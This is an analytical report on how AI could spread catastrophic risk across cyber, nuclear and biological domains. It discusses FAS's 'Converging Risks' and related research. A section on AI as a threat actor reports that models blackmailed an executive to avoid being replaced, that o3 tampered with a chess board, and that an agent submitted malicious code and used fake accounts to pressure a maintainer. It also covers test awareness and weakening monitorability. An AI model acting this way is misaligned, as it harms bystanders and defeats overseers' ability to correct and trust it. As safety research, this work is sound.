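Safeguards offer less protection on open-weight models, since users can remove them. AI Security Institute researchers found that the best open model they tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for models from earlier in 2025. GPT-6 may have widened the gap again. A lag of several months leaves time to repair a lot of widely used software, but replacing old equipment in power stations takes far longer.

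Better software around a weaker model can shorten the head start further. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the American consulting firm in which only Claude Mythos broke into a live network. Inexpensive added software then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. A company that decides what to restrict by testing its model without such software could therefore underestimate how useful the model is to an attacker.

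Restricted release also depends on preventing theft of the model, so the roundtable's concern about weights is more important now than it was in 2025. In his background paper, Chaudhry notes that a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train and far less to steal. He cites a RAND study that identified 38 ways to steal or compromise weights, including bribing an employee and breaking into a data center.

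Stealing a customer's access is even easier. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models between December 2025 and August 2026. This suggests that the restrictions have worked so far, though the company can count only the misuse it detects.

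## AI systems as a source of threat in their own right

In the cases so far, a person or a government chose the target and used AI as a tool. On the autonomous-power view, an AI system could also become the attacker itself. FAS and FLI discussed this possibility at their AGI workshop in September 2025, and *Converging Risks* returns to it in most of its chapters.

### What the workshop meant by AGI

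Much of the discussion was about the term AGI. OpenAI's stated mission concerns AI systems "generally smarter than humans", yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "not a super useful term". Speakers offered three definitions, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo of January 2026. One described mental labor on a vast scale, like having millions of programmers, with their number depending only on computing power. Another described "deception machines" that would keep governments and armies in a permanent fog of war. A third defined AGI as a system that can "automate the process of automation" by greatly speeding up AI research.

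These definitions describe quite different things. A system could do the work of a million programmers without deceiving anyone, and a fairly simple program could flood a government with false reports. The definition based on AI research is the most relevant to loss of control because it describes recursive self-improvement.

Participants agreed that exam scores were a poor basis for any definition. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate research, work alone for long periods or shape military decisions, and they thought all three depended on better reasoning. Stephenson's background paper uses the more common comparison with human workers and describes a Google DeepMind scale that runs from "no AI" through "competent", the level of a median skilled adult, to "superhuman". Such a scale suits the participants' expectation that the important abilities would arrive unevenly.

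The memo's forecasts for AGI range from within this decade to ten or twenty years away, and some people think the concept is too incoherent or remote to deserve officials' time. Several participants pointed out that experts had kept moving their forecasts earlier. Most seem to have accepted that uncertainty is a reason to plan early. That is true of cheap measures such as wargames but less obviously true of expensive ones, since someone who expects AGI in twenty years could reasonably wait before paying for a new agency.

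Workshop panelists were skeptical of a "Manhattan Project" for AI, because private companies do most of the research and much of it is open. They also doubted that the United States and China were running the same race. China's "AI Plus" strategy aims for 90% adoption across the economy by 2030, while competition among companies drives the American pursuit of AGI more than any government plan does. Several speakers linked such competition to loss of control, warning that a system built to reach goals in a competitive or profit-driven setting might deceive people or avoid shutdown if that helped it succeed.

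The most distinctive of FAS's six policy options is a coordination hub, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, that would combine intelligence and contingency planning but wouldn't direct AI development. The others are capability-based definitions, government testing, regular wargames, secure channels for companies to report incidents, and closer work with allies. The reporting channels may be the most useful against loss of control, since a company would probably see the early signs before any official did.

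### The argument and its weak points

*Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that AI could itself be a threat actor. The argument depends on four claims, about training, goals, access and oversight.

Developers train AI systems on measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as high ratings from evaluators or completed tasks. A system can then score well by pleasing evaluators instead of being accurate, or by completing a task unsafely. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticizes research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with people's, but acknowledges a large literature on how such training targets go wrong.

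The objection is that a poor target usually produces a bad habit, such as flattery, rather than a goal that a system pursues in every situation. Summerfield and colleagues also note that a language model has no single character, because a prompt can make it play many roles. This makes a secret, lasting goal less plausible. It is less reassuring about harm within one assignment, since an agent can do a lot of damage in only six hours.

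The theory of convergent instrumental goals holds that systems with very different aims would find the same intermediate steps useful. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any aim. If an agent had a 1% chance of being switched off each day, it would finish a one-day job 99% of the time but a 100-day project only 37% of the time. Preventing shutdown would therefore help greatly with the long project but hardly at all with the short job.

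But this shows only what would be useful to an ideal planner. Some versions of the theory average over every possible goal, whereas developers choose what to train for, can reward a system for accepting shutdown, and can keep assignments short. This is the most speculative of the four claims, though it has become more relevant as assignments have grown longer.

Companies give AI systems tools, memory and credentials because the systems are much less useful without them. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists critical infrastructure, financial services and AI safety research among the areas where agents may work, and notes that the potential harm grows with an agent's access. People decide how much access to give, so a bank can let an agent read accounts without letting it move money. But each restriction reduces the labor the agent saves, and a competitor may be less careful.

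Finally, overseers may not notice that a system's behavior has diverged from what they intended. Training rewards behavior that passes inspection, so a system may learn to pass inspections without learning to behave well. A long plan, however, gives overseers many chances to notice it. If each of 20 steps carries an independent 10% chance of detection, the plan has a 12% chance of going unnoticed. The calculation fails if the system behaves well whenever it detects a check, or if the overseers have a blind spot that covers every step.

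The claims depend on one another, because a badly trained system with no access can do little harm, and good oversight could catch one that had access. FAS is therefore cautious, writing that greater capability does not automatically produce harmful intent and that the systems of May 2026 did not appear to have all the abilities needed for a loss of control.

*Converging Risks* describes two ways people could lose control of AI. In a "fast takeoff", automated AI research quickly produces systems that nobody can restrain. In "gradual disempowerment", people hand decisions over bit by bit to systems they understand less and less. This second scenario requires only that people keep delegating, as an officer does when approving a target every ten seconds. The objections above mostly don't apply to it, because no system has to resist shutdown or deceive its overseers.

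### A weakness that produces its own attacker

FAS argues that with AI, vulnerabilities can create the threat. In most security problems, the attacker exists before the vulnerability does. With AI, failures in training, oversight and deployment might together produce a system that pursues its own objectives. That system could then exploit other weaknesses, such as by corrupting data that people rely on or taking advantage of staff who approve whatever it proposes.

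FAS compares a capable AI system with broad permissions to an insider, who is dangerous because he already has credentials and knows how the organization works. FAS concludes that alignment failures in such a system, meaning failures to make it behave as people intend, would be closer to insider threats than to ordinary software defects.

Comparing AI systems to insiders is helpful because organizations have long experience with insiders. They limit permissions, keep records and require two people for the most dangerous actions. Some safeguards against insiders work poorly for AI systems, though. The threat of prison doesn't deter software. Requiring two people works because they are unlikely to share the same flaw, but two copies of one model share all their flaws. An employer can also get to know an employee over many years, while a company may replace its model every few months.

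This makes the TVC formula harder to use, because the formula is easiest to apply when threat and vulnerability are separate. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance that its AI system attempts serious sabotage at 1%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 20%. The chance of successful sabotage is then 0.2%. Better oversight that halves the success rate would cut this to 0.1%. If the same oversight, applied during training, also halves the chance of an attempt, the result is 0.05%. Weaker oversight that doubles both of the original numbers would raise the chance of successful sabotage to 0.8%. An official who counts oversight only under vulnerability will therefore underestimate its effect.

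People also disagree about whether a model can intend anything, so officials could treat unauthorized harm by agents as DHS treats accidents, by estimating how often it occurs. The factors would still depend on each other, but developers can retrain a model, an option governments don't have with terrorist groups.

### The blackmail experiment

FAS describes the controlled demonstrations of such behavior as "early, limited evidence". The best known comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, which also compares AI systems to insiders. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the main scenario, they told the model to promote American interests. The model then read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it with a system with the opposite goal.

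Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did so until the researchers made a small addition to the prompt, which raised its rate to 12%. Either the planned replacement or the conflict of goals could produce harmful behavior on its own, but the researchers found none when both were absent. The models often behaved this way even when directly ordered not to.

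Anthropic acknowledges how artificial the test was. The emails implied that honest persuasion had already failed and that nobody senior was available, so blackmail looked like the only way to succeed. Models generally used ethical methods when any were available. At the time, Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use.

### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, who all worked at AISI, think this kind of evidence proves much less than readers tend to assume. They distinguish capability (whether a model can do something) from propensity (whether it tends to try). An elaborate story that leaves blackmail as the only option shows that a model can produce blackmail, but not how often it would try it in an ordinary office.

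They draw a comparison with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected many such anecdotes without asking how often they would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace analyzed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

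Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming, including anecdotes, missing controls, weak theory and language that attributes beliefs and desires to models. In one famous story, GPT-4 tricked a TaskRabbit worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Summerfield and colleagues also criticize a study of AI models cheating at chess because it counted some merely unexpected moves as hacking, though they accept its finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

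They suggest a good test for experiments in which a model is told both to finish a task and to shut down. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, the original result comes from conflicting instructions and has little to do with survival.

Only some of this criticism applies to the blackmail experiment, which had a control condition and reported rates for many models. The objection to its contrived scenario does apply, and nobody should expect a 96% rate in real offices. But rare situations can still produce many cases. If one assignment in a million put an agent in a comparable position, and companies gave agents a billion assignments a year, even a 10% rate would mean 100 cases. Nobody knows the real numbers, which is a good argument for the more careful research that Summerfield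 and colleagues want. They say they want it because the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

### Real people in a test

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how, during cyber evaluations in July 2026, AI agents acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

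*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied the model in simulated versions of the evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems.

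This answers part of the criticism from Summerfield and colleagues, who had compared a model to an actor whose behavior as a gangster on stage predicts little about his behavior at home. In July the model's reasoning described the situation as a simulation, but the software maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

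The incident happened during a test of hacking ability, so it is less surprising than if a bookkeeping agent had started hacking. It supports the claims about training and access more than the claim about instrumental goals, because attacking a bystander to finish a task is not evidence that the agent sought survival or power.

UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. According to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened that access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October. People can evidently restrict access once they see a reason to. But these specialists in dangerous AI had misjudged how much access to allow, and an ordinary company could easily do the same. Theirs was one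 of several such incidents across the industry.

### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. In some of the early evidence, models were shown transcripts and identified better than chance which ones came from evaluations. Summerfield and colleagues object that this doesn't show a model can recognize its own situation, just as software that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes can't necessarily detect whether its own computer is indoors.

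In a more relevant experiment from Anthropic's blackmail research, Claude had to judge before acting whether it was being tested. It misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. In the AISI incident, by contrast, Mythos 5 attacked while reasoning that its targets were simulated. A model that believes it is being tested, rightly or wrongly, can therefore look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in use. Testers can't correct for this by assuming that every result is too favorable.

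The problem also makes progress hard to judge. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it treats as real and 0.1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognizes half of all tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.55%. If its successor misbehaves at the same rates but recognizes 90% of tests, they will measure 0.19%. The new model will look almost three times as safe, although it behaves no better in real use.

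Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they could tell they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its newer models can often tell when they are in a test. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, which should help because models are less likely to mistake real work for a test.

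AI models are now commonly used to review other models' actions and the reasoning they write out as they work, but this oversight could deteriorate. In May, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how that might happen. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

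That weakens the argument that a long plan gives overseers many chances to catch it. It also strengthens the case for limiting access, which doesn't depend on reading a model's reasoning correctly. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Companies could apply the same principle to the agents they deploy by withholding any permission a job doesn't need, even from a model that has passed every test.

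## How harm could spread from one domain to another

Nuclear war, pandemics and cyberattacks have long had their own specialists, agencies and treaties. *Converging Risks* takes its title from the claim that AI is wearing down this separation, so that trouble in one field can more easily cause trouble in another. FAS considers this shift from "domain-specific risk to system-level risk" the most important change that AI brings. It spreads the argument over several chapters, but the steps are roughly these:

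1. Biologists, hackers, army officers and intelligence analysts increasingly use the same general-purpose AI systems.
2. Those systems depend on shared data, cloud services and electricity.
3. AI speeds up events, which leaves people less time to notice a failure and step in.
4. A failure in one domain can therefore reach others before anyone stops it.

### How much of the argument rests on evidence

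The first premise is well documented. US forces have reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran, a Chinese espionage group used it to break into companies, and Anthropic offers a version to biomedical researchers. But using the same system doesn't connect its users. Two hospitals that buy the same model of thermometer can't infect each other through it, although a design fault would give both of them wrong readings. The premise therefore supports concern about shared faults more than concern about chain reactions.

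There is also good evidence for the second premise, at least in general terms. FAS points to Iran's attacks on data centers and to damaged undersea cables in the Baltic. But outsiders can't tell how much any particular military system depends on commercial services, because governments keep most of that information secret.

Shared services make rare failures more likely to happen together. If two agencies' computer systems each suffer a serious failure about once a century, and the causes are unrelated, both will fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If half of each agency's risk instead comes from a single cloud company that serves them both, they will fail together about once in 200 years.

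The evidence that AI leaves less time to intervene is strongest for cyberattacks, because a model has broken into a well-defended simulated network in just over five hours. The evidence is weaker for nuclear crises, where AI could give leaders either more time or less.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that failures could spread. How often they would spread depends on what is in place to stop them. In its chapter on consequences, FAS gives no case in which AI carried a failure from one domain into another. Others who share the worry also rely mostly on judgment. For example, *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reported that more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons in Rome in July 2026, at a meeting that warned of an "AI-nuke nexus" eroding human control.

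### NotPetya

The best real example in *Converging Risks* is NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in June 2017. According to the International Cyber Law Toolkit's *NotPetya (2017)*, the attackers hid it in an update to MeDoc, a tax program that many Ukrainian businesses used. It then spread with the help of EternalBlue, an attack tool that the US National Security Agency may have developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Ukraine, the United States and Britain blamed Russia.

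NotPetya copied itself from one computer to the next without anyone clicking on a link. It looked like ransomware but essentially destroyed its victims' data (Fortune, 2018). About 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine. The rest were spread across Europe, the United States, Australia and Russia, which cited its own infections when it denied responsibility.

NotPetya hit the shipping company Maersk, disrupting loading and unloading at 76 of its ports, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck lost about $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. Reported losses at six of the largest victims add up to about $2.3 billion, so the total depends heavily on estimates for everyone else.

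NotPetya shows that, even without AI, one small software company can be a shared weakness for thousands of organizations, and harm can spread from computers to ports and factories faster than people can respond. The internet arguably reshaped global risk across domains, at speed and within already complex systems, before AI did, although FAS calls AI the first technology to do so.

AI could make such an outbreak harder to stop. NotPetya could use only the methods its creators had built into it, so defenders who understood those methods could block it. Malware that contained a capable AI model, or connected to one, might look for a new way into each network. This is conjecture, but recent progress in automated hacking makes it reasonable.

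The outbreak reached radiation monitors at Chernobyl, but staff switched to taking readings by hand, and the disruption didn't become a nuclear emergency.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

FAS uses two theories of accidents to explain why some failures spread and others don't. The first is normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow set out in 1984, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that operators can't interrupt the sequence.

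A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, someone can move the class. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and engineers know how it can fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. The political scientist Scott Sagan later applied the theory to nuclear weapons.

High-reliability theory is more hopeful. Dietterich (2018) recounts in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that it comes from researchers who studied how nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids avoid accidents. They found that the safest organizations share certain habits. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to simplify and a commitment to resilience. On an aircraft carrier, for instance, even a junior sailor who spots a loose tool on the deck can halt landings. Dietterich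 argues that people and AI systems working together in high-risk jobs must meet the same standard.

A good safety record fits both theories, so it is difficult to tell which is right. A plant with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 74% chance of running for 30 years without one, and its managers might then credit their discipline for what was mostly luck.

Both theories can also be partly right. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from the rules during quiet periods. This does little harm while the system has some slack, but it leaves staff unprepared if the system becomes tightly coupled again.

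In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) think AI companies are drifting in a similar way. They compare these companies with the organizations behind the Challenger space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and argue that an organization can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. The comparison is a useful warning, but because all three cases ended in disaster, it can't show how often organizations with the same habits avoid one.

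The UK AI Security Institute came closer to the high-reliability ideal when it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July 2026 incident and published what it had learned.

### Four difficulties that AI adds

FAS thinks AI creates four difficulties for both theories: scale, speed, visibility and control.

High-reliability habits are hard to scale because they developed inside single, tightly run organizations, such as an aircraft carrier under one captain. An AI system that sorts satellite images may involve a model developer, a cloud company, a contractor and a military agency, and perhaps none of them could stop the whole operation.

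Speed matters because both theories assume that people have some time to intervene. Visibility matters because careful organizations depend on noticing small signs of trouble, which is hard when nobody can explain a model's output. Both theories also assume that people make the final decisions, and human control may weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

Speed may be the easiest of the four to manage, because engineers can build in delays. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. In Perrow's terms, the pause loosened the coupling. But the pause required an exchange with the authority to stop trading, and no such authority exists for rival governments' AI systems.

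### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or escalate a crisis. A spreading failure could do the most damage by undermining this stability, and FAS identifies four ways AI could make such a failure more likely.

The most familiar of the four ways harm could spread is misinterpretation. Officers might mistake a fault in their own software for an enemy trick, or a real attack for a fault. If faster analysis leads everyone to expect faster decisions, officers also have less time to find out which it is. FAS considers this loss of time the most structurally significant of the four.

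Escalation can also cross domains. If a country bombs an enemy radar that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, the enemy may think a nuclear attack is beginning. Some actions, such as missile strikes, can't be undone, and leaders may defend a mistaken strike because admitting the mistake would look weak.

In *Introduction*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe similar dangers from cyberweapons, AI, space systems and advanced conventional missiles. They report that the specialists in their collection are pessimistic about the short to medium term. But they also explain how the same technologies could help. Better analysis can pick out real signals, spying on a rival's networks can clarify its intentions, and accurate long-range missiles give leaders an alternative to nuclear weapons.

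The war in Ukraine gives the optimists some support. Trinkunas and Lin note that both sides have used new technologies heavily and that this has not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. But escalation may have been closer than it appears, since the Biden administration seriously feared in late 2022 that Russia would use a battlefield nuclear weapon.

The danger also differs from one country to another. In an episode of the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), Michael Horowitz discussed the particular risk that machine-speed conflict poses for countries that can't be sure of retaliating after a first strike. If an attack destroyed 90% of an arsenal, a country with 1,000 warheads would still have 100, but a country with 20 would have two and would be under much more pressure to fire early.

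### What rivals believe about each other's AI

A government can also destabilize a crisis by exaggerating its AI capabilities to deter enemies or impress investors. FAS warns that rivals who can't check the claim may assume the worst and act on it. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, likewise argues that secrecy about military AI encourages worst-case assumptions and destabilizing races.

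Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed that this "missile gap" didn't exist. Photographs of a data center reveal its size but not what its models can do, so a mistaken belief about AI could last longer.

The belief that a rival will gain a permanent lead in AI could be dangerous even if very powerful AI never arrives. FAS warns that leaders who hold it may weaken their own safety rules or disrupt the rival's AI infrastructure before the lead appears. Such sabotage would start a military crisis over a forecast about technology. Leaders who expect progress to be gradual and easy to copy have much less reason to attempt it.

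### A blackout during a crisis

FAS briefly mentions a hypothetical case in which hackers break into an energy system and the loss of power degrades AI-enabled surveillance. Placed in a nuclear crisis, it might unfold like this:

1. Two nuclear powers are in a standoff, with their forces on alert.
2. Criminals break into a power company's network and cause a blackout.
3. A data center that analyzes satellite images loses power, and its generators fail.
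4. Officers can no longer follow what is happening at the rival's missile bases.
5. They conclude that the rival has blinded them to hide its preparations for an attack.
6. They ready their own missiles, and the rival notices.

Parts of this sequence have happened. Hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. The mistake in the fifth step would be understandable, because cyber operations do accompany real attacks. Trinkunas and Lin note that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and in its operation against Venezuela in January 2026.

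The third and fourth steps are less likely, and the last is pure conjecture. Data centers usually have backup power, and armed forces have other sources of images. Officers who lost their view of the bases would still have the separate satellites and radars that detect a launch.

Four safeguards could keep the blackout from leading to disaster: the generators, the other images, officers who consider an innocent explanation, and a call to the rival. If each has a one in ten chance of failing, independently of the others, all four will fail in one of every 10,000 such blackouts. But a crisis strains all four, and if each one's chance of failing rises to three in ten, they will all fail in 81 of every 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a record of harmless blackouts in peacetime would offer limited reassurance about a blackout during a crisis.

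A less obvious attack might be worse. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) argues that the cyberattacks most likely to cause escalation exploit people's trust in data to make their decisions worse. Officers would notice a blank screen, but they might not notice that images of the missile bases had been altered. *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast episode with Schneider, warns that the risk of such manipulation grows as surveillance networks become more entangled with AI.

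According to Schneider, a central hub that processes all of a network's information is efficient but also a tempting target, which can encourage deliberate escalation. Networks that are complex, or that mix nuclear and conventional functions, make inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely. A government that replaced its hub with many linked sites could therefore reduce the first risk but increase the second, unless it kept the links simple.

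FAS names four habits of policymakers that would make a misreading more likely. They may trust an AI system's output because it seems objective. They may take a "better safe than sorry" step, such as putting bombers on alert, that frightens the other side. They may act mainly to end uncertainty they find hard to bear, and they may come to value speed over deliberation. Overconfidence is a danger as well as fear. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used wargames to study cyber operations in nuclear crises, and its findings point to the role of confidence that may be misplaced.

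FAS recommends wargames for exploring such situations. They suit the problem well because the danger comes from how people interpret each other. However, one author designs wargames and so has an interest in recommending them.

### The worst cases and who would suffer

FAS classifies harm by its magnitude, its duration and its "systemic depth", or how far it reaches into political, economic and social life and how hard it is to repair. NotPetya scores high on cost but lower on the other two, since most of its victims recovered. A severe pandemic would score high on all three. The scheme also covers small, frequent errors, which can add up and destroy people's trust in a system. It has no common scale, so readers can't use it to judge whether a brief disaster is worse than a long decline.

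The worst cases in *Converging Risks* are stress tests, and FAS doesn't estimate how likely they are.

| Domain | Worst case | How the harm could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attackers use AI to develop and spread a disease faster than officials can respond | The pandemic damages economies and governments |
| Nuclear and radiological | A group attacks a nuclear site or spreads radioactive material, or a warning system misleads leaders | Panic and economic disruption follow, or nuclear forces go on alert |
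| Cyber | Coordinated attacks disable power, banking, transport or hospitals | Power cuts disrupt communications and military readiness |
| Information | AI-made falsehoods destroy trust in the news | False reports of an attack influence a decision to retaliate |
| Loss of control | An AI system operates beyond anyone's control | The system uses cyberattacks, money and deception to cause harm |

Most of these cases stay closer to their own domains than the report's title suggests. A pandemic would damage the economy whether or not AI had helped cause it. The clearest examples of harm spreading between domains are the cyber and information cases, in which a power cut or a false report affects military decisions.

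FAS offers the NotPetya malware and COVID-19 as partial analogies for an AI system beyond anyone's control, because both copied themselves and exploited existing weaknesses. It puts the economic cost of the pandemic at more than $10 trillion, about 1,000 times that of NotPetya. The analogies help explain rapid spread but are of little use for understanding an opponent that plans, since neither the malware nor the virus could change its aims to get around a defense.

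Some groups would be harmed more than others. FAS expects civilians to be especially vulnerable to mistaken strikes, false information and failures of essential services. Voters may be unable to tell whether an official or a machine was responsible for a disaster. Allies could suffer from each other's mistakes, particularly if they test their systems to different standards. Most of the computers affected by NotPetya were in Ukraine, but the largest reported losses were at multinational companies based elsewhere.

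### The case for keeping the domains apart

The main objection to the convergence claim is that each domain still has its own barriers. A hacker who steals the design of a virus still needs a laboratory to make it, and nuclear weapons still have locks and authentication checks. Lindsay writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that the difficulty of gaining remote access to nuclear command systems and covertly controlling them "cannot be overstated". Because these barriers are so different, no single advance in AI is likely to remove them all.

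The historical record also supports this objection. Schneider describes scholars who studied past cyber operations and found little evidence that they lead to escalation. Governments tend to react less emotionally to cyber operations than to bombs. Most of this evidence comes from situations less dangerous than a nuclear standoff, but Schneider also says that research predicting nuclear instability too often rests on unfounded hypotheses.

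Barriers protect equipment better than they protect judgment. An electronic lock can stop a hacker from firing a missile, but not a president who wrongly believes an attack has begun. Lindsay acknowledges that cyber operations against nuclear command systems could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis. Harm would therefore most plausibly spread between domains through what people believe, and FAS places much of its emphasis there.

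A second objection is that treating everything as connected makes it hard to set priorities. The five domains in the table have 20 possible one-way links. A team that spent three months on each link would need five years, and some, such as the one from biology to cyberattacks, hardly seem worth the time. FAS concedes that policymakers must choose among risks with limited resources, but it doesn't rank the links. Meanwhile, faster software repairs and better DNA screening would be useful even if the domains were unconnected.

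Specialists who work separately can still miss a weakness they share. The power company in the blackout case may not know that a data center on its network handles military images, and the officers may not know how long the generators will run. Finding these dependencies is probably the most practical use of the idea of convergence, and it doesn't require a general theory.

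## What the project recommends to governments

The policy chapter of *Converging Risks* starts with a foundation of government expertise and coordination, because the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) doubts that Washington has enough people who can ask the right questions and understand the answers. Officials need those skills to discover, for example, that one power company supplies both a hospital and a data center full of military images. FAS builds five "pillars" on this foundation: testing and early warning, rules for AI models and access to them, rules for deployment, an advantage for defenders, and resilience when prevention fails.

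The arrangement follows the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, which the psychologist James Reason popularized. Every layer of defense has holes, and a disaster happens only when the holes line up. FAS therefore wants more layers and better evidence about where the holes are.

The briefing booklet keeps the foundation but lists six recommendations because it separates early-warning indicators from testing. In it, the Federation of American Scientists also suggests that CAISI, the Department of Commerce's testing center, should lead many of the activities that concern the most capable systems.

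### The foundation and the five pillars

| Part | Factor it mainly lowers | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation: expertise and coordination | All three | Congress, CAISI and agencies that hire technical staff |
| 1. Testing and early warning | All three, by reducing uncertainty | CAISI and other government testers, with AI companies |
| 2. Rules for models and access | Threat and vulnerability | AI companies, under government requirements |
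| 3. Rules for deployment | Vulnerability and consequence | Agencies and companies that use AI in high-stakes work |
| 4. Favoring defense | Threat and vulnerability | Government funders and buyers, and AI companies |
| 5. Resilience | Consequence | Cyber and health agencies, hospitals, utilities and local governments |

FAS assigns the factors itself but often doesn't name who should act, so the third column partly follows from the kind of measure.

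As a foundation, FAS wants CAISI to have the staff and money to run fast, independent evaluations, perhaps alongside a new federally funded research center. It also proposes a National AI Reserve Corps and a pool of experts who already hold security clearances, because a crisis may last only days and ordinary federal hiring takes much longer. Its model for cooperation with industry is the partnership in which Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American warhead stockpile, developed nuclear safeguards for AI models. FAS also wants governments to warn each other of AI incidents through classified and unclassified channels.

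Testing and any rule that depends on a test result can't work without this foundation. FAS writes that none of the pillars can, but some measures, such as hospitals backing up their records, don't depend on whether CAISI has enough engineers.

The second pillar covers what AI companies build and who can get it. FAS suggests restrictions on advanced chips, stricter protection of model weights as models become more dangerous, and research on "unlearning", which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Developers would also write safety plans that explain which capabilities trigger extra safeguards. FAS admits that such controls are brittle, since open-weight models can spread without them.

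Rules for deploying AI would depend on the stakes. An office tool for drafting letters would face few requirements, while a system that influences a military strike would need independent evaluation, a log of its actions, a tested fallback, and an operator with the time and authority to overrule it. FAS wants training to correct both automation bias and its opposite, "algorithmic aversion", in which people stop trusting a useful system after seeing it fail. It also proposes a national hub where companies and agencies report AI accidents and near misses. There is a precedent in aviation, where American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them.

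To favor defense, the government would pay for AI tools that find and repair software flaws, screen DNA orders and detect outbreaks. Access to AI would have three tiers: wide for low-risk defensive capabilities, managed for medium-risk ones, and closed by default for the most dangerous, with exceptions for trusted defenders. FAS expects most of these restrictions to hold only for a while, so it wants regular reviews of when to lift them.

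Resilience includes backups, divided networks, medical countermeasures and plans for telling the public what has happened. FAS also wants officials to rehearse the worst cases, including an AI system beyond anyone's control, so they know beforehand who has the legal authority to act and whom to call. Developers would build shutdown and rollback mechanisms into the most consequential AI systems. FAS warns against using resilience as an excuse to tolerate preventable hazards.

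### The four parts of TEVV

TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The four overlap in ordinary speech, but a program that screens DNA orders shows the difference.

- **Testing** means running the program under set conditions and recording what happens. Engineers might feed it 1,000 past orders and note which ones it flags.
- **Evaluation** means judging the program against criteria, for example that it should catch 99% of dangerous sequences and flag no more than 1% of harmless ones.
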